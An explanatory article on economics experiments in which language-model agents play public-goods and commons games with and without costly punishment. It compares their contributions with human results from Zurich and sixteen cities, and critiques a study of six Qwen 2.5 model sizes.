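# Language model agents in public-goods and commons games with and without punishment

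## The public-goods game and what adding punishment can reveal

A public-goods game is an economics experiment about paying for something that everyone enjoys. Each player receives some money, called the endowment, and decides how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter enlarges the pool and splits it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing little or nothing. A player who does that is called a free rider. When people play repeated rounds, their contributions usually decline, but contributions usually rise once players can pay to punish free riders.

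Researchers now run the same game with language models as players. High contributions from a model are hard to interpret, because the model could contribute to raise its own earnings, from a fixed tendency to give, or because its training text describes how people play. Running the game with and without punishment can distinguish some of these explanations, though how well it does so depends on the game's payoffs.

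### The payoffs

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, wrote player $i$'s earnings in one round as

$$\pi_i = y - g_i + a\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j, \qquad 0 < a < 1 < na$$

Here $y$ is the endowment, $g_i$ is what player $i$ contributes, $n$ is the number of players, and $a$ is the marginal per-capita return, the amount each player gets back from one token in the pool. A contributor loses money on every token because $a$ is below 1, but the group gains because $na$ is above 1.

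Their experiment gave each of 4 players 20 tokens per round and returned 0.4 tokens to every player for each token in the pool. Several studies of language models have used the same numbers. If all four players contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one keeps everything, the pool holds 60 tokens, the three contributors earn 24 each, and the free rider earns 20 + 24 = 44. A player earns 12 more by keeping all 20 tokens than by contributing them, whatever the other three do, so keeping them is what game theorists call a dominant strategy.

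Some papers define the game by a multiplier. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it by the number of members. With four members this is the same game, since each token returns 1.6 / 4 = 0.4 to each member. With seven members a token returns only about 0.23 to each, so free riding can be much more tempting in one experiment than in another with the same multiplier.

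### Putting a language model in a player's seat

A program keeps the accounts and sends each player a prompt containing the rules and the history of the game. The model replies, and the program reads a number from the reply. Teo (2026) printed the prompts in full in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. The neutral prompt describes a four-person decision task over 10 rounds, sets out the 20 tokens and the 0.4 return, and asks participant P1 for a whole number between 0 and 20 on the last line. From the second round on, the prompt also lists the results of earlier rounds. In Teo's sample history, P1 put in 12 tokens in round 1, the others put in 10, 14 and 8, and P1 earned 25.6.

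Each player is a separate instance of a model and receives information about the other players only as numbers in that history. The model's weights stay the same between rounds, so any change in its contributions over the game must come from the text of the prompt or from randomness in how the model picks its words. Teo also ran base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and only continue a text. Their prompt therefore stops mid-sentence, just before the number the model has to supply.

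Prompts differ in whether they give the player a goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left goals out and asked for a contribution and a short justification. The punishment-game prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) instead makes the player's own total score its only objective.

That difference can outweigh everything else in the experiment. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Fehr and Gächter's game, including the punishment stage, on four models. Without any stated goal, the agents contributed something in 84.8% of their decisions. Then the researchers added one sentence to every player's profile: "You take the option that leaves you the most credits." Contribution frequency fell by 78.6 percentage points, to about 6%. A different sentence, saying that the player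 contributes about what it expects the others to contribute, raised the frequency by 12.0 points. Moving that sentence from the end of the profile to near its beginning removed 7.9 points of the gain, while moving the money sentence changed its effect by only 0.2 points.

A prompt that tells the model to maximise its own score tests whether it can work out which choice scores highest. Free riding under such a prompt reflects obedience as much as selfishness. A prompt that sets no goal comes closer to testing the model's default behaviour, though the rest of the wording still affects its choices.

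### How much punishment it takes

In the punishment arm of an experiment, each round has a second stage in which players see one another's contributions and may spend their own tokens to reduce another player's tokens, which is called costly punishment. In Teo's version, a player can assign up to 10 points to each of the others. Each point costs the sender 1 token and removes 3 from the target, who does not learn who sent it.

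The free rider who earned 44 tokens would have earned 32 by contributing, so free riding gained 12. Four punishment points remove 12 tokens and cancel that gain. A fifth point leaves the free rider with 29, less than contributing would have earned. Smaller shortfalls take fewer points to offset. Each token held back gains its owner 0.6, so one point, which removes 3 tokens, cancels the gain from withholding five.

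This calculation assumes that nobody punishes a full contributor. A payoff-minded player is deterred from keeping its tokens only if it expects to receive over four more punishment points for keeping them than for giving them. Punishing contributors shrinks that difference. In the baseline runs of Liu and colleagues, 52% of punishment went to players who had contributed at least their table's average.

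Punishment can deter free riding even when it is uncertain. Suppose the other three players would together send a free rider 10 points, but only some of the time. Ten points remove 30 tokens, so the threat deters a player who cares only about average earnings if the chance of punishment is above 40%. At 40%, the expected loss is 0.4 × 30 = 12 tokens, which equals the gain from free riding.

Fehr and Gächter used a different price list in the 1999 paper. Each point took away a tenth of the target's first-stage earnings, and the cost to the sender rose more steeply the more points it sent to one player. Three points cost 4 tokens if one player sent them all, but only 1 token per sender if three players sent one each. Three points cut a lone free rider's earnings from 44 to 30.8 tokens, below the 32 it would have earned by contributing. Deterring full free riding against three full contributors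 therefore takes fewer points than under the 1-to-3 rule, which matters when a study compares its agents with the older human data.

### Who would pay for it

Five points deter a free rider only if another player will send them. Suppose all four players care only about their own tokens, and all of them know this. In a last round that everyone knows is the last, sending a point costs 1 token and brings nothing back, so nobody punishes. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat is not credible and nobody contributes. Play in round nine cannot change what happens in round ten, so the same reasoning applies to round nine, then to round eight, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Selfish players who reason this way contribute zero in both arms, and Fehr and Gächter used that as the benchmark for their experiment.

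They conjectured that real groups are mixed. Some people are selfish, some give if others give, and some will pay to punish free riders even when they gain nothing by it. Without punishment, the others can respond to selfish players only by ceasing to contribute, so contributions fall. With punishment, even a minority of willing punishers can keep the whole group contributing fully, because contributing is then in the selfish players' interest.

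When the game has no known end, punishing can earn back its cost. Say one contributor spends 5 tokens to punish a free rider, who then contributes 20 in the next round. The punisher earns 0.4 × 20 = 8 more tokens and is 3 ahead. But the two other contributors also earn 8 more without spending anything, so each of them would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, as Price et al. (2002) note, crediting earlier work by Yamagishi. A player who contributes but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider and ends up better off than the punishers. Punishing the non-punishers does not solve this, because that also costs tokens and players would again rather leave it to others.

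A language model's contributions and its use of punishment should be measured separately. An agent that contributes 20 tokens every round but never assigns a punishment point may be leaving enforcement to the others, or it may have no tendency to punish.

### Six kinds of player

The usual summary of a two-arm experiment is the punishment effect, which is the mean contribution in the punishment arm minus the mean in the no-punishment arm. The table lists the behaviour to look for from six kinds of player when the return is below 1 and the players know when the game ends. Saying that a model "expects" punishment here means only that its contributions are the ones that would be profitable if punishment were coming.

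| Player | Without punishment | When punishment is added | When punishment is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser who expects punishment | Contributes 0 | Rises in the first round, by as much as it takes to avert the expected points | Drops to 0 at once |
| Payoff maximiser who expects none | Contributes 0 | Stays at 0 unless points actually arrive | Stays at 0, or returns to it |
| Conditional cooperator | Follows the others, often downwards | Rises if it expects the others to give more | Falls once it expects or sees the others give less |
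| Unconditional contributor | Gives a fixed amount | No change | No change |
| Model repeating the published human result | Starts near half the endowment and declines | Rises, even if the punishment is too weak to matter | Declines again |
| Model repeating typical human contributions without the reasons for them | Gives about half the endowment | No change | No change |

A payoff maximiser who expects punishment contributes strategically, giving only when doing so increases its payoff. An unconditional contributor gives the same amount whatever the incentives or the behaviour of others. Both may contribute 20 tokens every round in the punishment arm, so distinguishing them takes data from outside that arm. In the no-punishment arm, the strategic contributor drops to 0 while the unconditional contributor still gives 20. Raising the return above 1 is a further test. Contributing then increases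 a player's own payoff even without the threat of punishment, so a payoff maximiser gives everything in both arms, while an unconditional contributor gives the same amount as before.

Strategic contributors stop giving when enforcement ends. Unconditional contributors keep giving, but free riders can exploit them. For example, a player who gives 20 tokens to a pool shared with three free riders earns 8 tokens a round, while each free rider earns 28.

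The selfish player in the backward-induction argument maximises its payoff and expects no punishment, and Liu and colleagues came close to producing such a player on purpose. When every profile included the money sentence, contributions nearly vanished despite the punishment stage, and punishment fell from 6.7 acts per run to about 1.8. An agent in those groups had little to fear, since the others had the same instruction. A zero punishment effect from such agents would therefore be weak evidence about their reasoning, because a payoff maximiser is right to ignore a threat that nobody will carry out.

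Timing helps separate a player who foresees punishment from one who reacts to it. Nobody has been punished yet when players make their first contributions, so any difference between the arms in that round is a threat effect, the part of the punishment effect that comes from expecting punishment. Fehr and Gächter saw people's contributions jump as soon as they introduced punishment and drop as soon as they removed it. A model can show the same pattern only if it has read about the punishment stage before it decides what to contribute. The rules in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* include that stage, but none of the contribution prompts that Teo prints mentions it.

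Conditional cooperators are hard to study in groups of identical agents because contributions can fall even when no player is selfish. If four players each start by giving 10 tokens and then give 80% of the previous round's average, each gives about 1.3 tokens by round ten. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, offer a similar explanation for the decline among people, many of whom want to contribute, but somewhat less than the others do. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a simple conditional-cooperation program through ten rounds of the game, and its contributions fell from 0.48 to 0.07 of the endowment.

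If the four players match the average exactly, however, contributions stay where they started, as they also would if each player gave a fixed amount regardless of the others. Specifying the others' contributions can distinguish these cases. Teo's prompts ask the model to suppose that each of the other three players contributes a given number of tokens, and repeat the question for values from 0 to 20. The model is cooperating conditionally if its contribution rises with the stated amount, and giving a fixed amount if its contribution doesn't change.

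The last two kinds of player arise because the models' training text may well include accounts of these experiments. A model that has absorbed the finding that punishment raises contributions could reproduce the human pattern in both arms without weighing payoffs, and its play in the standard game would not reveal this. One check is to make each punishment point remove a tenth of a token instead of three tokens. Even if the other three players assigned the maximum of 30 points, a free rider would then lose only 3 tokens, against a gain of 12 from free riding. A payoff maximiser would keep free riding, while a model that repeats the published result would still raise its contribution.

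Bin Tareaf applied this idea to other games. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Ordinarily, both get nothing after a rejection. In the altered version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting, and so earns more by rejecting any offer below 40. Qwen3-32B, one of the twelve models in the study, rejected offers from 10 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, a cutoff close to the one people use in the ordinary game. Bin Tareaf describes payoff reversals for four games, which do not include the public-goods game. Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the game, to name the experiment from its instructions. A model that passes this test could be reciting remembered answers when it plays, but an economics student would pass too and could still play by the payoffs.

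A model that only repeats the typical human contribution is harder to detect. It has learned that people give about half their tokens, but not the conditional cooperation that makes them change their contributions in later rounds. It can match human data very well in round one and then keep giving the same amount. In a two-arm experiment, it looks exactly like an unconditional contributor who gives 10 tokens. Changing the cover story might change its contribution, but other kinds of player can also be sensitive to wording.

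Agents' written justifications give some evidence of why they contribute what they do. In one example quoted by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers), contributed nothing in a group without sanctions because, it wrote, there was "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation". A payoff maximiser who would respect a credible threat might give the same reason. The statement does not prove that this reasoning led the model to contribute nothing, but it does imply a testable prediction that the same model should contribute more where sanctions exist.

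### Taking less instead of giving more

Some of the experiments replace the public good with a common-pool resource, a shared stock such as a fishery that regrows but collapses if the players take too much. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call contributing to a common good the inverse of extracting from one. Leaving a fish in the water is like putting a token in the pool, because the player gives up its full value now and everyone shares the later benefit.

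Suppose every fish left in the water becomes two by the next season, when four fishers divide the catch equally. A fisher who leaves one fish gives up 1 fish now, and each of the four later receives half a fish. The marginal per-capita return is 0.5, so the temptation to free ride has the same form as before. A free rider is a player who takes more than its share of a sustainable harvest, and punishment reduces that player's catch.

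The public-goods game is an imperfect match for a fishery game. Every round of the public-goods game begins with a fresh endowment, so a bad round does no lasting damage, whereas overfishing in a single season can empty a lake permanently. The benefit of restraint is also limited in a fishery, because fish beyond what the lake can support add nothing to later catches. Finally, a model that tends to answer with small numbers, for whatever reason, looks like a free rider when asked how much to contribute but like a careful steward when asked how much to catch.

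## What people do when punishment is added or removed

Fehr and Gächter ran their experiment with 112 students at the University of Zurich in January and February 1996. Forty of the students stayed in the same groups of four throughout. The other 72 played in sessions of 24, and a computer assigned them to new groups every round. Every student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The order varied between sessions, and the students learned about the second part only after finishing the first.

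| Mean contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment | Punishment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 | 9.5 |
| Fixed groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 | 15.0 |
| Changing groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Changing groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 | 10.4 |

All ten fixed groups gave more with punishment than without it, with increases ranging from 5.8 to 13.1 tokens. In one group, all four members gave nothing in the final round without punishment and 20 tokens each in the final round with it. The changing groups never settled on a common level. In their last round with punishment, individual contributions ranged over the whole scale, and only 14% of players chose the most common amount, 15 tokens.

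Backward induction predicts zero contributions with or without punishment, so selfish play does not easily explain the final-round figures. Loyalty to a familiar group cannot explain the result either, because a player in the changing groups had less than a 0.05% chance of meeting the same three people in the next round. Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which that chance was zero, and behaviour did not differ significantly.

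Without punishment, players learned only their group's total contribution after each round, but with punishment they saw what each member had given. Some of the punishment effect may therefore come from players seeing individual contributions. Players stayed anonymous, though, and the program shuffled the list of other members, so nobody could follow one person from round to round.

### Why contributions fall without punishment

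The decline in Zurich was typical of such experiments. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve earlier ones in which free riding was also the dominant strategy. Average contributions were between 40% and 60% of the endowment in the first rounds, but in the last round 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

Conditional cooperation can explain why contributions start high and end low, which neither pure selfishness nor unconditional giving can. Teo asks models what they would give for each amount the others might give, a question that comes from a 2001 experiment on people by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr. Asking about every amount separates a player's willingness to match others from their guess about what the others will do.

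Suppose three players each match the average that the other three gave in the previous round, while a fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens, they drop to 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third, and about 0.3 by the tenth. A single free rider can therefore lower the contributions of three people who would otherwise have kept giving 10. Fischbacher and Gächter describe a decline that can happen without a committed free rider, among people who want to give slightly less than the others.

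In either case, the threat of punishment can preserve the contributions of people who do not need to be threatened. If it brings the fourth player up to 10 tokens, the three matchers stay at 10. A large effect of punishment therefore does not mean most players are selfish. *The nature of human altruism* (2003), a review of the experimental evidence, likewise concludes that a minority of altruists can lead a whole group to cooperate, or a few egoists can lead it to stop cooperating.

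### Expecting punishment and receiving it

If the threat of punishment raises contributions, the increase should appear in round 11, the first round under the new rules. In the groups with changing members that gained punishment then, contributions had fallen towards 2 tokens by round 10. They jumped in round 11 and kept rising, reaching 13 tokens by round 20.

The jump looks like an effect of the threat of punishment, but a fresh start could also produce one. The students had just heard that a new experiment was beginning, and they may have returned to the hopeful level of giving with which they started the first. A fresh start cannot fully explain the jump in the fixed groups, because all six that received punishment second gave more in round 11 than in round 1. Individual contributions had also just become visible, which could have contributed to the increase.

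Even if the threat of punishment alone raised contributions, players may have had two different motives. Some may have contributed more because they feared losing tokens, which is strategic contribution. Others may have expected the threat to make free riders contribute and raised their own contributions to match, which is conditional cooperation. Either motive would raise the group's average, so a jump in that average can't distinguish them.

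Free riders could expect to be punished. In the fixed groups, players who gave between 14 and 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. Each point removed a tenth of a player's first-stage earnings, so they lost about two thirds of those earnings. Players who gave more than the others' average also received some points, but far fewer, and the number did not depend reliably on how much more they gave.

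Fehr and Gächter estimated that each token below the others' average brought 0.42 additional punishment points in the fixed groups and 0.24 in the changing ones. In a fixed group where everyone gives the mean of 17 tokens, each player earns 30.2, so each point takes away about 3 tokens. A player who withholds one token gains 0.6 and loses about 1.3 through punishment. In a changing group where everyone gives 11.5, the gain is the same but the loss is only about 0.65. By this rough calculation, contributing was clearly the profitable choice in the fixed groups and close to break-even in the changing ones, which may partly explain why only the fixed groups converged on giving everything.

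Players also tended to give more after being punished. In the fixed groups, players who had given less than their full endowment were punished 125 times, and in 89% of those cases they gave more in the next round. The average increase was 4.6 tokens. In the changing groups there were 368 such cases, with an increase in 78% of them and an average of 3.8 tokens. Those who gave more did so in a new group that had not punished them. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, since a player who has just given very little has more room to go up than down.

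Fehr and Gächter thought that players had to actually punish for the threat to be fully credible. The timing fits that view, since contributions jumped when the rules first allowed punishment, before anyone had been punished, and kept rising as players used it. In the fixed groups, much of the punishment came in the early rounds.

### When punishment ends

The changing groups that began with punishment had been contributing about 12 tokens. When punishment was removed, their contributions dropped significantly in round 11 and kept falling until round 18, when they levelled off slightly below 2 tokens.

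The four fixed groups that lost punishment are a good test of whether cooperation becomes a habit. Their members gave most of their tokens during the ten rounds with punishment, averaging 18.1 tokens in the last one. Over the next ten rounds, without punishment, they averaged 7.4. If the first ten rounds taught them to cooperate for its own sake, the effect did not last once punishment was removed.

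Another worry is that people who have been contributing under threat might stop thinking of contributing as something they do willingly, and then give less once the threat is gone than people who never faced one. Some groups played without punishment first and others played with it first, so their contributions without punishment can be compared. The six fixed groups that started without punishment averaged 7.6 tokens in that part, almost the same as the 7.4 in the groups that had just lost it. Among the changing groups, the two sessions that had lost punishment averaged 2.7 and 4.0 tokens, compared with 4.5 in the single session that started without it.

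The fixed groups therefore show no lasting damage. The changing groups may show some, but the gap is small, and the two sessions run in the same order differ from each other by more than one token. The comparison also mixes the effect of losing punishment with the effect of experience, because players who lost punishment had already played ten rounds before the part without it.

### What punishment costs the group

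Higher contributions do not always mean higher earnings, because both the punisher and the punished player lose tokens. In Zurich, groups at first earned less with punishment than without it. The fixed groups earned more with punishment from round four onwards, but the changing groups did so only in the last two rounds.

By the final round, earnings were roughly 20% higher with punishment than without it in fixed groups, and 10% higher in changing groups. The gains would have been much larger without the tokens lost to punishment. The pool returns 1.6 tokens in total for each token put in, so average earnings before punishment are 20 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. In the final round, this comes to 30.9 tokens with punishment and 21.9 without it in fixed groups, a gain of 41%. In changing groups it comes to 27.4 and 21.1, a gain of about 30%. Punishment therefore used up around half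 of the extra earnings in fixed groups and around two thirds in changing groups, even in the final round.

Punishment thus takes time to benefit a group. A group that stops after three rounds earns less than it would have without punishment, while one that reaches full cooperation and seldom needs to punish can recover the early losses. Under the 1-to-3 rule, each point costs the group 4 tokens. Each additional token in the pool earns the group 0.6, so a point has to bring in nearly 7 additional tokens, over however many rounds its influence lasts, before the group breaks even.

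### Sixteen cities

The Zurich students mostly punished free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) found that this pattern is far from universal. They ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, who played for real money in fixed groups of four, with ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Players saw one another's individual contributions in both conditions, so the only difference was whether they could punish. The table gives mean contributions over all ten rounds of each condition and the difference, calculated from the published means.

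| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Punishment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
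| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

The increase was at least weakly significant in 11 cities, and the change was not significant in the other five. How much people gave without punishment poorly predicted how they would respond to punishment. Students in Muscat gave twice as much as students in Melbourne without punishment, but considerably less with it.

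The difference lay mainly in whom people punished. Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial when its target contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in some cities, but in others players punished generous contributors as harshly as free riders. Punishment of free riders varied much less from city to city. Punishment raised contributions less in cities where players spent more on antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across the 16 cities.

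In cities with more antisocial punishment, low contributors raised their contributions less for each punishment point they received, as one would expect if giving more did not protect them from punishment. Across groups, each additional point of average antisocial punishment was associated with contributions 2.2 tokens lower in rounds two to ten, after adjusting for the group's starting contributions. An additional point of punishment for free riding was associated with contributions only 0.5 tokens higher. These are correlations, and when groups are compared only within the same city, contributions are still 1.3 tokens lower for each additional point of antisocial punishment.

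Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players who were punished more in one round tended to punish more antisocially in the next, and this pattern was highly significant in seven cities. Since nobody learned who had punished them, a vengeful free rider could only guess that the high contributors were responsible. Herrmann and colleagues list other possible motives, including a wish to finish ahead of the others, which is cheap to satisfy under the 1-to-3 rule, and resentment of people whose generosity makes everyone else look bad.

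Antisocial punishment was also harsher in cities where, according to national surveys, people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. A comparison of sixteen groups of students cannot show that those conditions cause antisocial punishment, but the differences between the groups make it unlikely that a single number describes how people respond to punishment.

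In the first round of the punishment arm, before anyone had been punished, contributions were already lower in cities whose players later spent more on antisocial punishment. Perhaps those players foresaw that contributing would not protect them from punishment, or perhaps people who contribute little are also more inclined to punish contributors. In about half of the cities, contributions stayed near their first-round level throughout the game, so punishment there did more to keep contributions steady than to raise them.

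### The human figures used to judge models

Researchers who compare models with people have to choose one of these results as a benchmark. Teo uses the St. Gallen data, which cover 96 people in each round, and gives the human punishment effect as about 12 tokens, a rise from 3.0 to 15.2 in the final round. Over all ten rounds, the St. Gallen means differ by only 6.6 tokens. The final-round effect is usually larger because contributions without punishment have had nine rounds to fall. In the 1996 fixed groups, too, the effect was 9.5 tokens over the whole game and 15.0 at the end. Researchers should therefore compare a model's final-round result with the human final-round result, and its average over the game with the human average.

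Bin Tareaf instead takes the punishment benchmark from the 1996 experiment, and labels it as resting on a single study. The models play under the 1-to-3 rule, but each punishment point in 1996 took a percentage of the target's earnings, which hit free riders harder. When one player free rides on three full contributors, a point under the percentage rule takes 4.4 tokens from the free rider and 2.4 from a contributor, while a point under the 1-to-3 rule takes 3 from either. Heavy punishment also cost the sender more in 1996, when assigning ten points to one target cost 30 tokens, compared with 10 under the newer rule. A model could respond differently from the 1996 students partly because punishment has different costs and effects under its rule.

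### Sanctions over a shared resource

Laboratory experiments first tested costly punishment in commons games. Fehr and Gächter name a 1992 experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner as the closest precedent for their own. Its players harvested from a common-pool resource and could pay to punish one another. They stayed in the same group, did not know in advance how many rounds they would play, and could build individual reputations. Restraint and punishment could therefore both be profitable, so Fehr and Gächter removed those features to see whether people would punish without hope of a return.

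People who share a real commons can usually talk as well as punish, and talking changes the effect of sanctions. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues had 288 students manage a simulated common-pool resource for real money. Some groups began with neither communication nor sanctions, some with both, and some with sanctions only. Half of the groups later received guidance on discussing whether and why to use sanctions.

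Groups that began with both communication and sanctions, or with neither, quickly reached moderate cooperation through voluntary agreements, so they had little occasion to learn what sanctions could add. Groups that began with sanctions but no communication tended to abandon enforcement or build cruder versions of it when they had no guidance, and cooperation suffered. Cooperation improved when such groups received guidance, as they developed practices such as coordinating sanctions and avoiding overuse. These results show that people's response to a sanction depends on whether they understand its purpose, and that a group can cooperate fairly well by agreement alone. Because the design varies communication and sanctions together, it can't provide an estimate of punishment's effect like those in the tables above.

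### Whose cooperation depends on punishment

In the same 1996 sessions, Fehr and Gächter classed students as free riders if they gave nothing in more than five of their ten rounds without punishment. With punishment, those students gave 10 to 12 tokens more, but earned 16% less in fixed groups and 24% less in changing groups. This is about as close as the human data come to plain strategic contribution, where people give a good deal only when they could be punished for not giving.

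The free-rider label probably also covers some disappointed cooperators. It fits 20% of the students in fixed groups and 53% of those in changing groups. Nothing suggests that students in the changing groups were more selfish to begin with, so many of the additional free riders there may have been conditional cooperators who gave up after meeting new low contributors every round. Punishment would have affected these students' giving only through its effect on what others gave.

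On average, then, people's cooperation depends strongly on punishment, for several reasons. Across the 16 cities, punishment raised contributions by an average of 4.3 tokens out of 20, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 9.2. A model that contributed the same amount with and without punishment would look nothing like the students in Boston, but its averages could match those in Muscat. The Muscat students spent more on antisocial punishment than those in any other city, which offers an explanation for their flat result. Researchers can check whether the same explanation applies to a model by looking at whom it punished.

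## One model family at six sizes, with and without a punishment stage

Teo's paper, a single-author working draft from June 2026, tests one model family, Qwen 2.5, with and without a punishment stage. Alibaba released the family in 2024 with openly available weights. The six versions range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and all are small and old by 2026 standards. Because they share a design and training text, differences between them are more likely to come from size than differences between models from several companies.

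The game copies the one Herrmann and colleagues ran in sixteen cities, with fixed groups of four, ten rounds, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Teo ran 24 groups for each combination of settings, or 96 players a round, as in the St. Gallen data. The no-punishment arm has 360 combinations: six sizes, five temperatures (how random the word choice is), two levels of numerical precision, three cover stories, and versions with and without training to follow instructions. The main punishment comparison, in Appendix B of the draft, uses only instruction-trained versions and the neutral cover story.

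### The effect of adding the stage

| Mean contribution in the final round | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | People, as Teo gives them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 9.78 | 12.99 | 11.45 | 15.56 | 12.47 | 8.01 | 3.0 |
| With punishment | 9.53 | 10.79 | 9.12 | 13.59 | 10.29 | 7.50 | 15.2 |
| Punishment effect | −0.25 | −2.20 | −2.32 | −1.97 | −2.18 | −0.51 | about +12 |

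Contributions were slightly lower with punishment than without it at every model size. Teo concludes that punishment does not increase cooperation among these agents, and the table is consistent with that.

The comparison with the human effect of +12 is somewhat unfair to the models, because their contributions don't collapse without punishment as people's do and so have less room to rise. A 7B group that already gives 15.56 tokens could gain at most 4.44, and only the 32B model had room for an effect as large as the human one. With punishment available, the 7B model gives 13.59 tokens, fairly close to the human 15.2. At five of the six sizes, most of the gap between the model's effect and the human effect comes from the condition without punishment, where the models give far more than people do. The exception is the 32B model, which gives about 5 tokens more than people without punishment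 and nearly 8 fewer with it.

Appendix B gives no standard errors, confidence intervals or significance tests for these effects, so their size alone doesn't show whether they are real. If the final-round averages of the groups had a standard deviation of 3 tokens, for example, 24 groups in each arm would give a 95% interval of about ±1.7 tokens around each difference. The intervals for effects near −2 would then just exclude zero, while those for the 0.5B and 32B models would include it. The agreement in sign is better evidence, because if punishment had no effect and the six comparisons were independent, all six would have the same sign about 1 time in 32. A small negative effect is therefore plausible, but its size for any one model is poorly known.

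### What the model reads before it contributes

Teo's contribution prompts don't mention punishment, and Teo states that the appendix gives the exact text of every prompt an agent received. The model therefore receives the same text in round 1 of both arms, and any difference between the arms in that round is due to chance. Round 1 can't show a threat effect or distinguish a payoff maximiser that would respond to the threat of punishment from one that would ignore it, because neither has been told that punishment exists.

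Later rounds are less clear, because the prompt then includes the player's own past earnings. In the printed sample, the 25.6 tokens that P1 earned in round 1 are 8 + 0.4 × 44, the payoff before any deductions. The printed prompts don't show whether the program subtracts punishment from this figure in the punishment arm. If it does, four points against that player would reduce 25.6 to 13.6, and the prompt would show the low earnings without explaining them. If it doesn't, the contribution prompts contain no information about punishment, and even the final-round differences in the table above are due to chance.

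Either way, the models had much less information than the human players. The omission is easy to fix, as the prompts in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* show. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) made a similar mistake. It judged models' cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma (a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate) against what players should do when they know which round is the last. However, the prompts gave only the current round number. The corrected version withdraws the comparison because players can't reason backwards from a last round they haven't been told about.

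By the same logic, Teo's punishment effect measures how contributions react, if at all, to the consequences of a rule the contributor never read, not whether a model cooperates because of enforcement. The round-1 figures for the two arms would still be useful because they would show how much two identical experiments differ by chance.

### Whom the models punish

Teo measured how punishment was targeted by regressing the punishment each player received on that player's contribution. A positive slope means that higher contributors received more punishment.

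| Measure | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting slope in round 1 | 0.13 | 1.41 | 0.01 | −0.54 | 1.04 | −0.30 |
| Targeting slope over all rounds | 0.07 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.41 | −0.25 |
| Retaliation correlation | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models punished high contributors more, and the 32B model punished low contributors more. Teo likens the first pattern to the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found in some cities, but the resemblance is loose because even antisocial punishment in most of those cities was milder when the target had given more. Punishing the most generous player hardest would therefore be unusual among people too.

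The slopes imply that at 1.5B, each additional token contributed drew 0.62 punishment points, which cost the contributor 1.86 tokens on top of the 0.6 that contributing already cost. At 32B, each additional token contributed averted 0.25 points, which saved 0.75 tokens, slightly more than the 0.6 it cost. The largest model's punishment therefore created a small incentive to contribute, but its contributions didn't rise. Its earnings may have been the only sign of this incentive available to it. Targeting also doesn't explain how the effects varied with model size, since the 3B model punished without regard to contributions and showed the largest fall.

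The retaliation correlation relates the punishment a player received in one round to the punishment it sent in the next. Human antisocial punishment is often revenge, and Teo takes the near-zero correlations to suggest that the models lack any such computation. The punishment prompt, as printed, can't support that inference. It gives everyone's contributions this round and the cost of punishing, but no history, so a model can't use it to work out whether anyone punished it in the previous round and retaliate.

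The prompt also omits the rules of the main game, including the fact that tokens in the pot benefit the other players, so the model has to infer that a small contribution is the offence. A smaller model may simply match larger punishment numbers to larger contribution numbers, which would produce a positive slope without any attitude towards generous players. That is speculation, but the 7B results do suggest instability. The 7B model's slope is −0.54 in the first round and +0.54 over all rounds, although the prompt has the same form every time. Teo argues that the antisocial pattern is a reflex already present in round 1, which is true of the 1.5B and 14B models but not of the 7B model.

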